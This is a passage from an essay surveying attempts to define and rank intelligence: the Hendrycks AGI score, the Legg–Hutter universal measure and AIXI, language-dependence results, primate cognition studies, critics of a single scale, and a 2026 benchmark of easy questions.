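In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues use the human hierarchy of abilities as a checklist for machines. They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They start from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which grew out of Carroll's survey and earlier work. One version of the theory lists 16 broad abilities (*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, 2026). Hendrycks and his colleagues leave out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and base ten domains on the rest. Each domain is worth 10% of the total score, and 100% counts as AGI.

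| Domain (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

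Both models scored zero for storing memories because neither could keep learning from its experiences. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers hide this gap by letting a model read very long texts at once, which is costly and doesn't replace weeks of accumulated experience. In 2025 they expected no system to reach 100% within a year. In August 2026 their project website still listed only the totals for these two models, so the definition has no published score for newer ones.

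*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the definition with naming its comparison group precisely, but finds it unclear whether a model may rely on a person's prompts. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the equal weights are also a choice. They compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest part, but they add up the domain scores, so strength in one domain makes up for weakness in another. Because a system could score 90% and still be unable to form a lasting memory, they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

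The score is designed to stop at the human level. A score of 100% represents a well-educated person who is highly proficient in all ten domains, not the combined expertise of everyone. GPT-5 already has all ten points for mathematics, and a system that could outdo every living mathematician would get the same ten. Two systems could both score 100% even if one were far more capable than the other. A machine could also surpass people at almost everything and still score only 90% if it were deaf.

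## The Legg–Hutter measure, a formal scale that does not refer to humans

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence that doesn't mention humans and whose maximum is defined mathematically. The two computer scientists, who both now work at Google DeepMind, started from definitions by psychologists and found a common core, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed each part of that phrase in mathematics.

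An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to them. At each step, the environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent chooses its next action based on everything that has happened so far. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and earns a reward for a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to guess one head every time, but a good learner would notice if they were biased and change its guess. The rewards set the goal, so chess with a reward for checkmate is also an environment. The total reward in any environment is at most 1.

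The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

π is the agent's policy, the rule for choosing an action after every possible history. Each μ is an environment that a computer program can simulate, with or without chance events. *V*(π, μ) is the average total reward that the agent would collect in μ. *K*(μ), the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

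Each extra bit in that program halves the weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about a millionth. There are infinitely many computable environments, so no scheme could weight them all equally. These weights add up to at most 1, which keeps the score between 0 and 1.

Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. But the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers, and it gives 58 next. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, so they already reward people for using Occam's razor. The weights reward agents in general for using it too. They depend on how complex an environment is, not how hard it is, since a very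 complex environment might give full reward whatever the agent does.

The scale puts simple agents in a sensible order. An agent that acts at random does badly because it misses even the simplest patterns. Deep Blue also scores very low because it can only play chess, and even perfect play adds only the small weight given to chess. A basic learner that records which actions brought rewards beats both. It scores higher if it remembers more of its history, and higher still if it plans ahead. In one environment, an agent gets a small reward for sitting at the bottom of a playground slide, and it has to plan ahead to choose to climb instead, since climbing earns nothing until the agent slides down for a much larger reward.

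Legg and Hutter couldn't place people on the scale. A person should do well in very simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for signals from human senses, and Legg and Hutter wondered whether some learning programs might score higher. Unlike IQ, the scale has a defined top, but nobody knows where the human level is on it.

Speed doesn't count either, because the environment waits for the agent's next action. A machine that made the same choices as a person, but a thousand times faster, would get the same score. Legg and Hutter leave out efficiency on purpose. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

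### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

The ideal agent on this scale is AIXI, which Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI treats every computable environment as possible and initially weights each by 2^(−*K*). After each observation, it gives more weight to the environments that predicted it best. It then considers every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over all the environments. The Legg–Hutter formula measures the same average, so no agent can score higher.

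AIXI is best only on average, as Genewein and colleagues point out, so another agent can beat it in a particular environment. In Legg and Hutter's example, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. The player wins a note for each of the first twelve "Yes" answers but is shot for the thirteenth. A player who has learned the pattern says "Yes" again and dies, while one not intelligent enough to notice it may say "No" and survive. The player who learned should still score higher on a measure of intelligence, because that player did what the evidence supported.

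No computer can run AIXI exactly. To be sure of finding the shortest program for an environment, one would have to rule out every shorter program, but some of those run forever, and there is no general way to tell which. Even if *K* were known, working through every possible future would take far too much computation. Programs that approximate AIXI exist and improve with more computing power, but according to Genewein and colleagues, the crude versions need very rapidly growing amounts of computing power to improve steadily.

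The score also cannot be computed exactly. Legg and Hutter suggested estimating it by generating random environments, testing the agent in each, and weighting the results by program length. Legg and Veness (2011) found in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test was "not straightforward".

### One continuum from AGI to AIXI

Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, use the measure to place future AI on one continuum. AGI, set at the level of the median person, is the lowest of their three points. Superintelligence is well above it, and universal AI, their name for AIXI, is the end point. Because the score is continuous, they see no need to fix exact thresholds, as long as AGI and superintelligence are far apart.

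The ten-year test shows how far superintelligence is from AGI. It compares a superintelligence with tens of thousands of experts, a group roughly the size of a whole specialised research field or a large corporation, and requires it to do the same work at least ten times faster. A system that matched human experts at everything without surpassing them would fall between AGI and superintelligence.

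They also considered calling a system superintelligent once adding a large group of humans to it no longer improved its performance. This standard could be much harder to meet, since people might keep improving their own abilities with AI's help. They rejected it partly because it could wrongly suggest that people would then be obsolete, when the system would still need people to direct it towards results they find worthwhile.

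Genewein and colleagues say their use of the Legg–Hutter score is "not literal", and they don't calculate it for any system. Of the three points, only AIXI's position comes from the formula. The other two come from comparisons with people on tasks that people care about, each of which may carry very little weight in the score. If the shortest program for a task is 1,000 bits long, even a perfect result adds at most 2^(−1000). A system could therefore pass the ten-year test and still score below one that fails it, if the second did better in simple environments that nobody cares about. The definitions allow this, though it seems unlikely that a system so good at science would be bad at simple games.

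AIXI starts with no data and learns as it goes, whereas a language model has already been trained on a large part of the internet. Genewein and colleagues say the fair comparison is between AIXI and a model's whole training method, or between the trained model and an AIXI that has seen the same data.

### How the ranking depends on the programming language

The length of the shortest program for an environment depends on the programming language. Chess takes many lines in most languages, but one could design a language with a single built-in command for it. Chess would then have a very short program and a large weight.

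Suppose two agents, X and Y, face only two environments. In one programming language, the shortest programs for the first and second environments are one bit and three bits long, which gives the environments weights of 0.5 and 0.125. In another language, the lengths and weights are swapped.

| | Reward in environment 1 | Reward in environment 2 | Score with weights 0.5 and 0.125 | Score with weights 0.125 and 0.5 |
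|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.475 | 0.213 |
| Agent Y | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.363 | 0.513 |

X is more intelligent in the first language and Y in the second, although neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the language could change the ranking, but they pointed out that the difference in program lengths is limited. A program in one language will run in another with an interpreter added, so switching languages lengthens the shortest program by at most the interpreter's length. Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the languages were simple. However, even a 100-bit interpreter allows an environment's weight to change by a factor of up to 2^100, or about 10^30.

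*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much the choice of language can affect the scores. It allows any weights that some universal language can produce, not only exact powers of two. Suppose that AIXI, using an ordinary language, would start by moving left. One can define an environment that never gives any reward if the first move is left, and always gives full reward if it is anything else. Some universal language gives this environment 99.9% of the weight. On the resulting scale, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts by moving right scores at least 0.999.

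They also proved that any computable policy, including one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum in some language. Conversely, an AIXI built around a badly chosen language can score close to the minimum on an ordinary scale.

The second result uses what Leike and Hutter call a dogmatic prior. This prior puts a large weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a certain policy, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. An AIXI with this prior follows the policy unless it expects very little reward from doing so. Because the environment looks normal as long as AIXI follows the policy, AIXI never gets evidence that rewards would continue if it departed. A program that only makes predictions doesn't have this problem, because it sees what happens next whatever it predicted, while an agent sees only the results of the actions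 it takes.

Leike and Hutter proved that when every computable environment is included, no agent dominates any other. Wherever two agents would act differently, some environment gives full reward for the first agent's choice and nothing for the second's, and another environment does the reverse. Any ranking of agents across all computable tasks must therefore come from the weights given to the environments.

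### No free lunch

A related objection is that no method can be better than another in general. According to the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, all methods perform equally well on average when every possible problem has equal weight.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give the example of an unknown function that takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a number in the same range. It returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11, and the problem is to predict what it returns for 0. About 288 quintillion functions fit these three observations, and they divide equally among the nineteen possible answers. Most people would guess 0, because the function seems to leave numbers unchanged, but a certain cubic formula also fits and gives 9. If all the functions are equally likely,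 the observations give no reason to prefer 0.

Past success doesn't predict future success either. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a vast population of creatures, each born with a random function of this kind. Every day the creatures receive a number, and only those that return it unchanged survive. Of the creatures that survive three days, only one in nineteen gets a new number right on the fourth. Natural selection can't produce creatures that generalise unless the first generation already contains more of the simple functions than chance would give.

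Legg and Hutter correctly reply that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because they don't weight environments equally. Equal weighting is also an odd standard, since most of the functions in the example have no pattern to find. The theorem therefore leaves open the possibility of ranking minds, but any ranking of general ability needs unequal weights, and someone has to justify them. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts Legg and Hutter's focus on performance across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as grounds for the weights.

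In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) applies similar reasoning to AGI. Majumdar defines AGI by a list of requirements, such as succeeding on a large enough share of tasks, and proves that whether an agent meets them depends on how often each task comes up. The proof is that an agent qualifies when it faces only tasks it does well but not when it faces only tasks it does badly. Majumdar concludes that "this system is AGI" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the mix of tasks.

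The theorem doesn't support Majumdar's further claim that an arbitrarily small change in the mix can make an agent lose its status. It requires a change larger than the failure rate that the definition allows. An agent that comfortably meets the standard can withstand small changes. For example, if the definition tolerates failure on 5% of tasks and the agent fails on 1%, the agent keeps its status until just over 4% of the mix is replaced with tasks it fails.

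### Natural languages and tasks people care about

One reply to the language problem is that the damaging examples are contrived. Nobody would choose a language that describes an elaborate trap in a few bits, and Leike and Hutter agree that the languages in their proofs are unnatural. But it is hard to say what makes a language natural. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt by Markus Müller, who hoped to derive a stable set of probabilities for languages from how easily they can simulate one another. He found that no such set exists.

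Another idea is to allow only languages that translate easily to and from an ordinary one. But someone has to choose the ordinary language, and the rule might not exclude rigged languages. By Leike and Hutter's figures, a dogmatic language that keeps AIXI following a chosen policy until its expected reward falls to 0.001 needs only ten extra bits to run ordinary programs. Translation in the other direction is also fairly short if the chosen policy is simple, such as doing nothing.

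In *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, Hibbard (2011) showed that the Legg–Hutter measure is biased unless one limits which languages are allowed. He also proved a no-free-lunch result for a version of the measure based on finite machines. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) partly specifies the limit by requiring any class of natural languages to exclude those that assign weights arbitrarily.

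Ebtekar and colleagues, again including Hutter, give up on finding an absolute measure of simplicity. They admit that any set of preferences can be described as a preference for simplicity in a suitable language. They favour programs that are short for someone who already has certain information, which they call an "information vantage point". *Hamlet* is a long string of characters, but a reader who has memorised the play needs only its title. They prove that a rival predictor can beat theirs only to the extent that the rival's code already contains information about the data. This is a strong result about prediction, but it doesn't remove the problem Leike and Hutter found for agents that act. They also give up the idea of one scale for everybody, because different vantage points can give different weights.

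In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) builds a test from a similar idea, with a language model in place of the programming language. One sample sequence is Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro. The rule, "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy", has a short description for a model that knows geography, but would need a very long one for a computer without a map. The difficulty of a question is the number of bits needed to describe its rule, given the part of the sequence already shown, plus the logarithm of the number of steps needed to apply the rule. Each extra bit doubles the estimated effort of searching for the answer.

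Because the examiner starts from the rule, a fairly small model can check questions that much stronger models fail to answer. Twelve models did worse as the estimated difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. The test could still certify questions across a range of about 190 bits beyond what the strongest model could answer. Hernández-Orallo argues that the bits form a ratio scale, which would give quality superintelligence the unit it lacks, at least for finding patterns. But the estimates are upper bounds, since there may be a shorter rule that nobody has found. The scale also depends on the human culture that the language model has learned.

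Researchers can avoid the infinite sum by limiting the tasks. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), a study of energy efficiency, uses a finite list of tasks, each with its own weight. This makes the score computable, but it is an ordinary weighted average, and someone still has to choose the tasks and weights.

Genewein and colleagues suggest limiting the measure to tasks of "current and future human interest". A strict limit would invalidate many proofs that AIXI is optimal. A gentler version keeps every task but gives more weight to those that interest people, for example by choosing a language that describes them briefly. Either way, the scale refers to humans, which it was meant to avoid. Future interests are also hard to list. Someone listing important tasks in 1900 would have left out programming a computer.

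*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that a definition focused only on humans isn't general, and that many useful and important tasks are beyond people. These tasks are especially relevant to superintelligence, and a list of tasks based on present interests could easily miss them.

A large advantage of limiting the tasks is that one system can then dominate another, and so rank higher whichever programming language the measure uses. The proof that no agent dominates another relies on environments that reward or punish one particular choice forever, so it no longer applies if the list leaves those out.

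## The case against a single ladder of minds

The best-known picture of minds on one scale is a line with no formula behind it. It comes from *My Childhood Role Model*, a 2008 essay on the website Read the Sequences by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky wrote that in everyday life, intelligence seems to run from the "village idiot" to Einstein. The essay replaces this with a longer line that starts with a mouse and a chimpanzee, places the village idiot and Einstein close together a little further along, and continues far beyond both.

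Yudkowsky put the two people close together because their brains have the same parts. Einstein may have had a few minor genetic advantages, but the distance between the two is "tiny, in the space of brain designs", and much smaller than the distance from either to a chimpanzee. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who saw the diagram at a conference in 2006, objected that Einstein belonged far to the right.

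They may have had different quantities in mind, since two brains can be nearly identical in design but differ greatly in what they can do. In chess, a club player rated 1500 is nearly 1,400 points below Magnus Carlsen's peak. The gap between Carlsen and Stockfish is smaller, at 910 points, though that figure is uncertain. People therefore cover a long stretch of the line, at least for chess strength. The diagram also doesn't establish how far the line continues to the right. Yudkowsky filled that end with minds from science fiction, and admitted that fiction is not evidence.

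Other critics object to the line itself, wherever Einstein stands on it.

### Apes and young children

If people just had more of one general ability than apes, they should be ahead by about the same amount on every kind of task. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested this prediction on 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees aged ten on average, and 32 orangutans aged six on average. They chose such young children because reading and school had not yet shaped their thinking. The apes lived in sanctuaries and a care centre in Africa and Indonesia.

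Every participant attempted the same 16 tasks, which took three to five hours over several days. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, for example keeping track of a hidden reward or judging which of two quantities was larger. The other six were social, for example following someone's gaze or working out what a person was trying to do. The table shows the averages and five of the individual tasks.

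| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Finding a reward after it moves out of sight | 79% | 64% | 60% |
| Finding a reward after its location changes | 57% | 70% | 47% |
| Comparing quantities after an addition | 64% | 69% | 61% |
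| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |

The children did as well as the chimpanzees on physical tasks and much better on social ones. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from each other, which later give them access to the rest of their culture's knowledge. They also mention the possibility that humans specialise in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts, because the children did better on three of the four tasks about causes. Either explanation would make the human advantage uneven across kinds of task.

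Chimpanzees reliably beat the children on the last three tasks in the table. Each participant had only one try at the stick task, but the gap is much too large to be due to chance.

Whether one group dominates another also depends on how the tasks are divided. On the two averages alone, the children dominate the chimpanzees, since they tie on one and lead on the other. But neither group dominates when all 16 tasks are compared separately, because the chimpanzees score higher on six. Chimpanzees come closer to dominating orangutans, since they are ahead on 14 tasks and two percentage points behind on the other two, a difference that could easily be chance.

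The experiment compares apes with toddlers, so it can't show how an adult human ranks against a chimpanzee. Humans also designed and ran all the tests. A score of 68% means little by itself, because on many tasks a participant could get half or a third of the answers right by guessing.

Other species can't be neatly ranked below the apes. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave 18 macaques and baboons the same tests that apes had taken, and the monkeys scored largely like the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. According to Herrmann and colleagues, dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones.

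*A Circuit Model for Working Memory* describes an experiment by Inoue and Matsuzawa in which a chimpanzee beat adult humans at a memory task. The numerals 1 to 9 appeared briefly on a touchscreen before white squares covered them, and the participants had to touch the squares in numerical order. The chimpanzee had trained for the task, so practice may explain part of its lead.

### No neutral list of tasks

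Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection to a single scale rests on a definition of intelligence and doesn't depend on experiments with apes. Much as Legg and Hutter do, they define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. But a mind can be good at one goal in one environment and poor at another goal in another, so its intelligence has a great many dimensions. To combine them into one number, someone has to sort the goals and environments into types and weight each type. They argue that no way of doing this is correct, so any single score partly reflects its designer's choices.

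They imagine a Model X that assigns a system an intelligence of 3.56. They say there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different figure. A more elaborate formula doesn't help. It could, for instance, keep the total low whenever a system fails badly at something important, but someone would still have to decide what is important.

The human level can't settle how to rank minds either. It shifts, as it did when people stopped treating chess as the height of intellect after machines mastered it. It also favours what our species finds easy. People learn language more naturally than abstract logic, and a standard based on dolphins' abilities would count our inability to navigate by echo as a weakness.

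The argument is convincing against the idea that one weighting is correct, and the trouble Legg and Hutter's measure has with programming languages supports it. But the argument doesn't show that every comparison is arbitrary. If one mind dominates another, all weightings agree on the order. Even without dominance, all the weightings anyone would defend may agree. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves rely on such agreement when they say that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". If plausible measures of narrowness can agree, plausible measures of capability sometimes can too.

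They add that a single number loses a huge amount of information when abilities are only weakly correlated. The loss is smaller for language models, because their scores on different benchmarks correlate at about 0.7. That correlation helps in comparing one language model with another, but is of little use in comparing a model with a person.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe minds as more familiar or more strange depending on how much they think like us. A mind that behaves as we do but through different mechanisms is outwardly familiar and inwardly strange. They consider a dog's intelligence more familiar than an octopus's, and AI stranger than either, because even an octopus, like us, has a body to feed and an evolutionary history.

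Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect strange minds to be brilliant and inept in combinations that people never show. They follow the philosopher Susan Schneider, who calls AI systems "savant systems" if they far exceed people in some respects and fall well below them in others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel predict that this unevenness will last. They argue that as long as AI is built differently from a brain, people will probably keep some strengths that it lacks. They therefore think an uneven system is much more likely than a superintelligence that surpasses people at virtually everything.

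Chilson and Schwitzgebel take one example from programs that label photographs. Researchers can alter a picture too slightly for people to notice, yet the program confidently gives it the wrong label. A 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see, which counts against some critics' conclusion that the programs had never learned what the labels mean. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these errors to optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that humans lack general intelligence. In their view, we can't infer from a bizarre mistake that a system is unintelligent, or from a brilliant result that it is broadly capable.

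The prediction that these gaps will last is less certain than the description of them. A different design is a good reason to expect different mistakes, but any particular mistake may not persist in the next model. The forum post *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI* gives the example of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote 401 words when asked for exactly 269. A reader replied that OpenAI's model o3 got the same task right. The author answered that the real surprise was how abruptly a model's ability could drop, from expert level at one task to useless at a closely related one.

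### An exam made of easy questions

A better test of the prediction came in November 2026, in *Humanity's First Exam* by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google. They asked 18 models 544 questions that most people find simple, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. An original qualified only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four tries and at least three of four people got it right.

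On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. The researchers also calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each. On this stricter measure, the same five models averaged 86%, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra highest at 92%. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91% on a single try to 63%.

Part of the drop is arithmetic. If a model's errors fell at random and it got each answer right 97% of the time, it would get sixteen in a row right only about 61% of the time. The best models did much better than that, so their errors must be concentrated on particular questions that they repeatedly get wrong. In one family of questions about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Of the 108 answers to that variant, 78 were wrong, while the other three questions together produced only 11 wrong answers.

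These results don't show that the best models are below the human level. The people, who worked alone with pen and paper, got 90.8% of the original questions right, even though the researchers had dropped those that people found hard. The top models scored higher than that on a test designed to make models fail, although most of these models came out after the questions were written. Nobody gave people the repeated version. If mistakes were independent, someone with 90.8% accuracy would get four answers in a row right 68% of the time and sixteen in a row 21% of the time. A careful person would probably do better, because some people make mistakes much more often than others.

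The order of difficulty is stronger evidence that the models are strange than their failures are. People were least accurate on mathematical and rule-following questions (76%) and most accurate on questions about images (84%). The models showed the reverse pattern, scoring 98% on the mathematical questions and 83% on images. Across 19 narrower categories, human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64, so categories that were easier for people tended to be harder for models. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right.

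Kelly and colleagues warn that only the order of the categories is comparable, because the people and the models answered different sets of questions. The researchers may also have exaggerated the reversal by looking for questions that models get wrong. People and models share some weaknesses. Three of four people named a real treaty when a question asked about an event that had never happened, and about 8% of the models' wrong answers came from accepting a false premise or solving a familiar puzzle instead of the altered version they were given.

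The gaps are closing, at least on these questions. Claude Fable 5.1 got 50% on the strict measure, and its successor, Fable 5.2, got 74%. On the image questions alone, the models' scores ranged from 4% to 90%. Chilson and Schwitzgebel could still be right that some weaknesses will always remain, but any particular example will probably be out of date fairly soon.

### Trade-offs, human limits and the word "superhuman"

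Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, had made a blunter case in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), calling "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. He points out that nobody can rank animals as different as parrots, octopuses, whales and gorillas by intelligence. A squirrel, he says, can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do.

Kevin Kelly compares the ladder of intelligence to the old idea of a ladder of evolution. Every species alive today is the product of the same three billion years of successful reproduction, so a cockroach is as highly evolved as a person. This is a fair point about evolution, but an equally long history doesn't imply that species have equal abilities, or that their abilities can't be compared.

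He also argues from engineering, where improving one quality usually means sacrificing another. No single machine beats an average person at every physical task, even after 200 years of industry, and he expects the same of minds. Such trade-offs limit what a designer can do with fixed resources, but with more resources a new design can beat an old one on every quality being compared. A lorry is faster than a horse and cart and carries more, but it can't reproduce or live on grass, so the result still depends on which qualities are compared.

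In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Judah Goldfeder, Yann LeCun and colleagues argue that human intelligence is not general. Evolution equipped people for survival, so tasks that matter for survival, such as walking over rough ground, feel easy to us even though they are very hard to program. Chess feels hard, but a program that beats every human is now fairly easy to write. They conclude that Carlsen, the best human player, is good at chess only by human standards. They say we think of ourselves as general because we can't see our blind spots.

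Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that a brain could learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains never have enough of these, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

That is also true of any physical machine, and most of the possible problems have no pattern to find, so we can't use the size of the sliver to distinguish a person from a chimpanzee, or a superintelligence from either. Their more useful argument is that humans are a poor choice for the centre of a scale. They propose AI that can learn to surpass people at anything important that people do, and can also do useful things that people can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns new tasks. Someone would still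 have to decide which tasks are important.

In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024), a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, objects to the word "superhuman". At a conference in 2023, Vallor asked the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a system without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman just by solving problems faster. Vallor argues that being better than people at calculation is very different from being more than human. Vallor also criticises OpenAI's definition of AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", because it reduces human intelligence to what markets will pay for.

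Bostrom's definition of superintelligence avoids part of this objection because it concerns only cognitive performance, so a machine could meet it without feeling anything. But some of what Vallor lists does affect performance. A person can judge well or badly what a grieving friend needs to hear, and a test of paid office work would probably not measure this skill. OpenAI's definition in effect gives each task a weight, and if wages set the weights, looking after one's own children has a weight of zero.

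### Realists and pluralists

In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Ninell Oldenburg, Ruchira Dhar and Anders Søgaard describe two camps in disputes like these. Realists hold that intelligence is one universal capacity, that science can discover what it is, and that we can rank systems by how closely they approach it. Pluralists hold that there are many kinds of intelligence, that each can be understood only in its own environment, and that comparing different kinds of system is impossible or meaningless.

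A desert ant finds its way home across featureless ground by keeping track of how far it has walked and in which directions. This method would fail badly in a forest, where landmarks work better. A realist says that ants and people solve the same problem of planning a route in different ways. A pluralist replies that "planning a route" is a human description, and that the ant and the person face different problems because they are different creatures in different places.

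Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge a problem with this strong form of pluralism. If every way of coping successfully with some environment counts as intelligence, then every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest that pluralists would do better to compare other properties, such as a system's efficiency, inventiveness, or danger to others.

Most of the critics above are not pluralists in this full sense. Kevin Kelly comes closest, though even he says machines already exceed us in certain dimensions. Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply one definition of intelligence to people, dolphins and software, which a strict pluralist wouldn't do. They deny only that the results add up to one number. Goldfeder and colleagues are willing to rank chess players, including non-human ones.

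Oldenburg and colleagues also connect realism with worries about superintelligence, and pluralism with worries about particular uses of AI, such as bias in criminal justice. The connection is loose, because some of the people most worried about superintelligence agree that intelligence isn't one quantity.

### Many abilities, one winner

Yudkowsky is one of them, despite the line he drew in 2008. He and Nate Soares wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose website has a page titled *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?* They answer that it isn't, and that animal intelligence isn't either, yet humans "blow chimpanzees out of the water". They say a similar gap could open between AI and us, whatever complications and limits AI turns out to have.

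The newsletter AGI Friday makes the same reply using a parody, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*. The parody argues that no machine could ever be larger than a human, because "largeness" might mean height, weight or volume, and people differ in all three. This is absurd because a container ship is larger than a person by every one of those measures. A quantity with many dimensions can still give a clear ranking when the gap is large in all of them. The ranking is less clear for a fishing line, which can be much longer than a person and weigh almost nothing. The dispute is over whether AI will far exceed humans in every dimension of intelligence, like the ship, or only in some, like the fishing line.

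If the reply means dominance in the strict sense, it sets too high a standard. Even people don't dominate squirrels, if Kevin Kelly is right that squirrels are better at remembering where thousands of acorns are buried. A machine doesn't dominate a person if the person does better on a single task. Adding tasks to the list can never change that, and a longer, more finely divided list makes dominance less likely. A system could cure every disease and still not dominate an eight-year-old who is better at recognising their own grandmother by her footsteps.

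Bostrom's "virtually all" allows for exceptions like these, but someone has to count them, which brings back Chilson and Schwitzgebel's problem. Suppose a system beats the best human on 990 tasks out of 1,000, which sounds like virtually all, and loses on the other ten. If someone divides each of those ten into fifty narrower tasks, for example by separating counting mugs from counting keys, the same system loses on 500 tasks out of 1,490, or about a third.

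The idea of a single ladder has returned in a milder form, because one can ask how much weight the exceptions would need to reverse the ranking. Suppose the system leads people by 40 points on the tasks it wins and trails by 20 on those it loses. If points are comparable across tasks, the system has the higher average unless the tasks it loses carry at least two-thirds of the total weight. Anyone who denies that it ranks above people would have to justify giving that much weight to tasks involving mugs and keys. A ranking that holds under every defensible choice of weights is firm enough for most people, even though no single score is the right one.

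AGI Friday concedes that chimpanzees may be smarter than people in a few specific ways, but says that at some point this stops mattering. People can irrigate deserts, wipe out diseases and drive a car on the moon, and chimpanzees survive because people let them. This argument replaces a long list of tasks with a single measure, which is who controls what happens. Other measures are possible, but this one is relevant to someone worried about losing control. A pluralist could accept it too, since it compares how dangerous two systems are to each other.

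The example of people and chimpanzees is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because part of the gap between the species comes from numbers and inherited knowledge rather than from differences between individual brains. People reached the moon collectively, using tools and knowledge built up over thousands of years. Herrmann and colleagues think that a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human skills. That needn't reassure anyone about AI, which learns from the same inherited knowledge and can run in many copies.

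Remaining weaknesses could still affect how such a contest goes. A commenter on the AGI Friday post predicts that AI systems will always do some things that look incredibly dumb and are bad for them, however skilled they become. The commenter adds that a capable system will probably learn to work around its weak spots, as people turn on a light before they enter a dark room. For example, a model that counts badly could write a short program to count, though the rules of *Humanity's First Exam* didn't allow this. But a system can work around a weakness only if it detects it in time, and KataGo's own estimates gave almost no warning that it was about to lose its ring of stones.

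## Perplexity and capability indexes as measures of today's AI

Ranking AI systems became a practical matter in November 2026, when OpenAI suggested that developers use one number to help decide when to hold back. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks most techniques for building AI harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. If so, progress in prediction should be a good guide to progress in AI.

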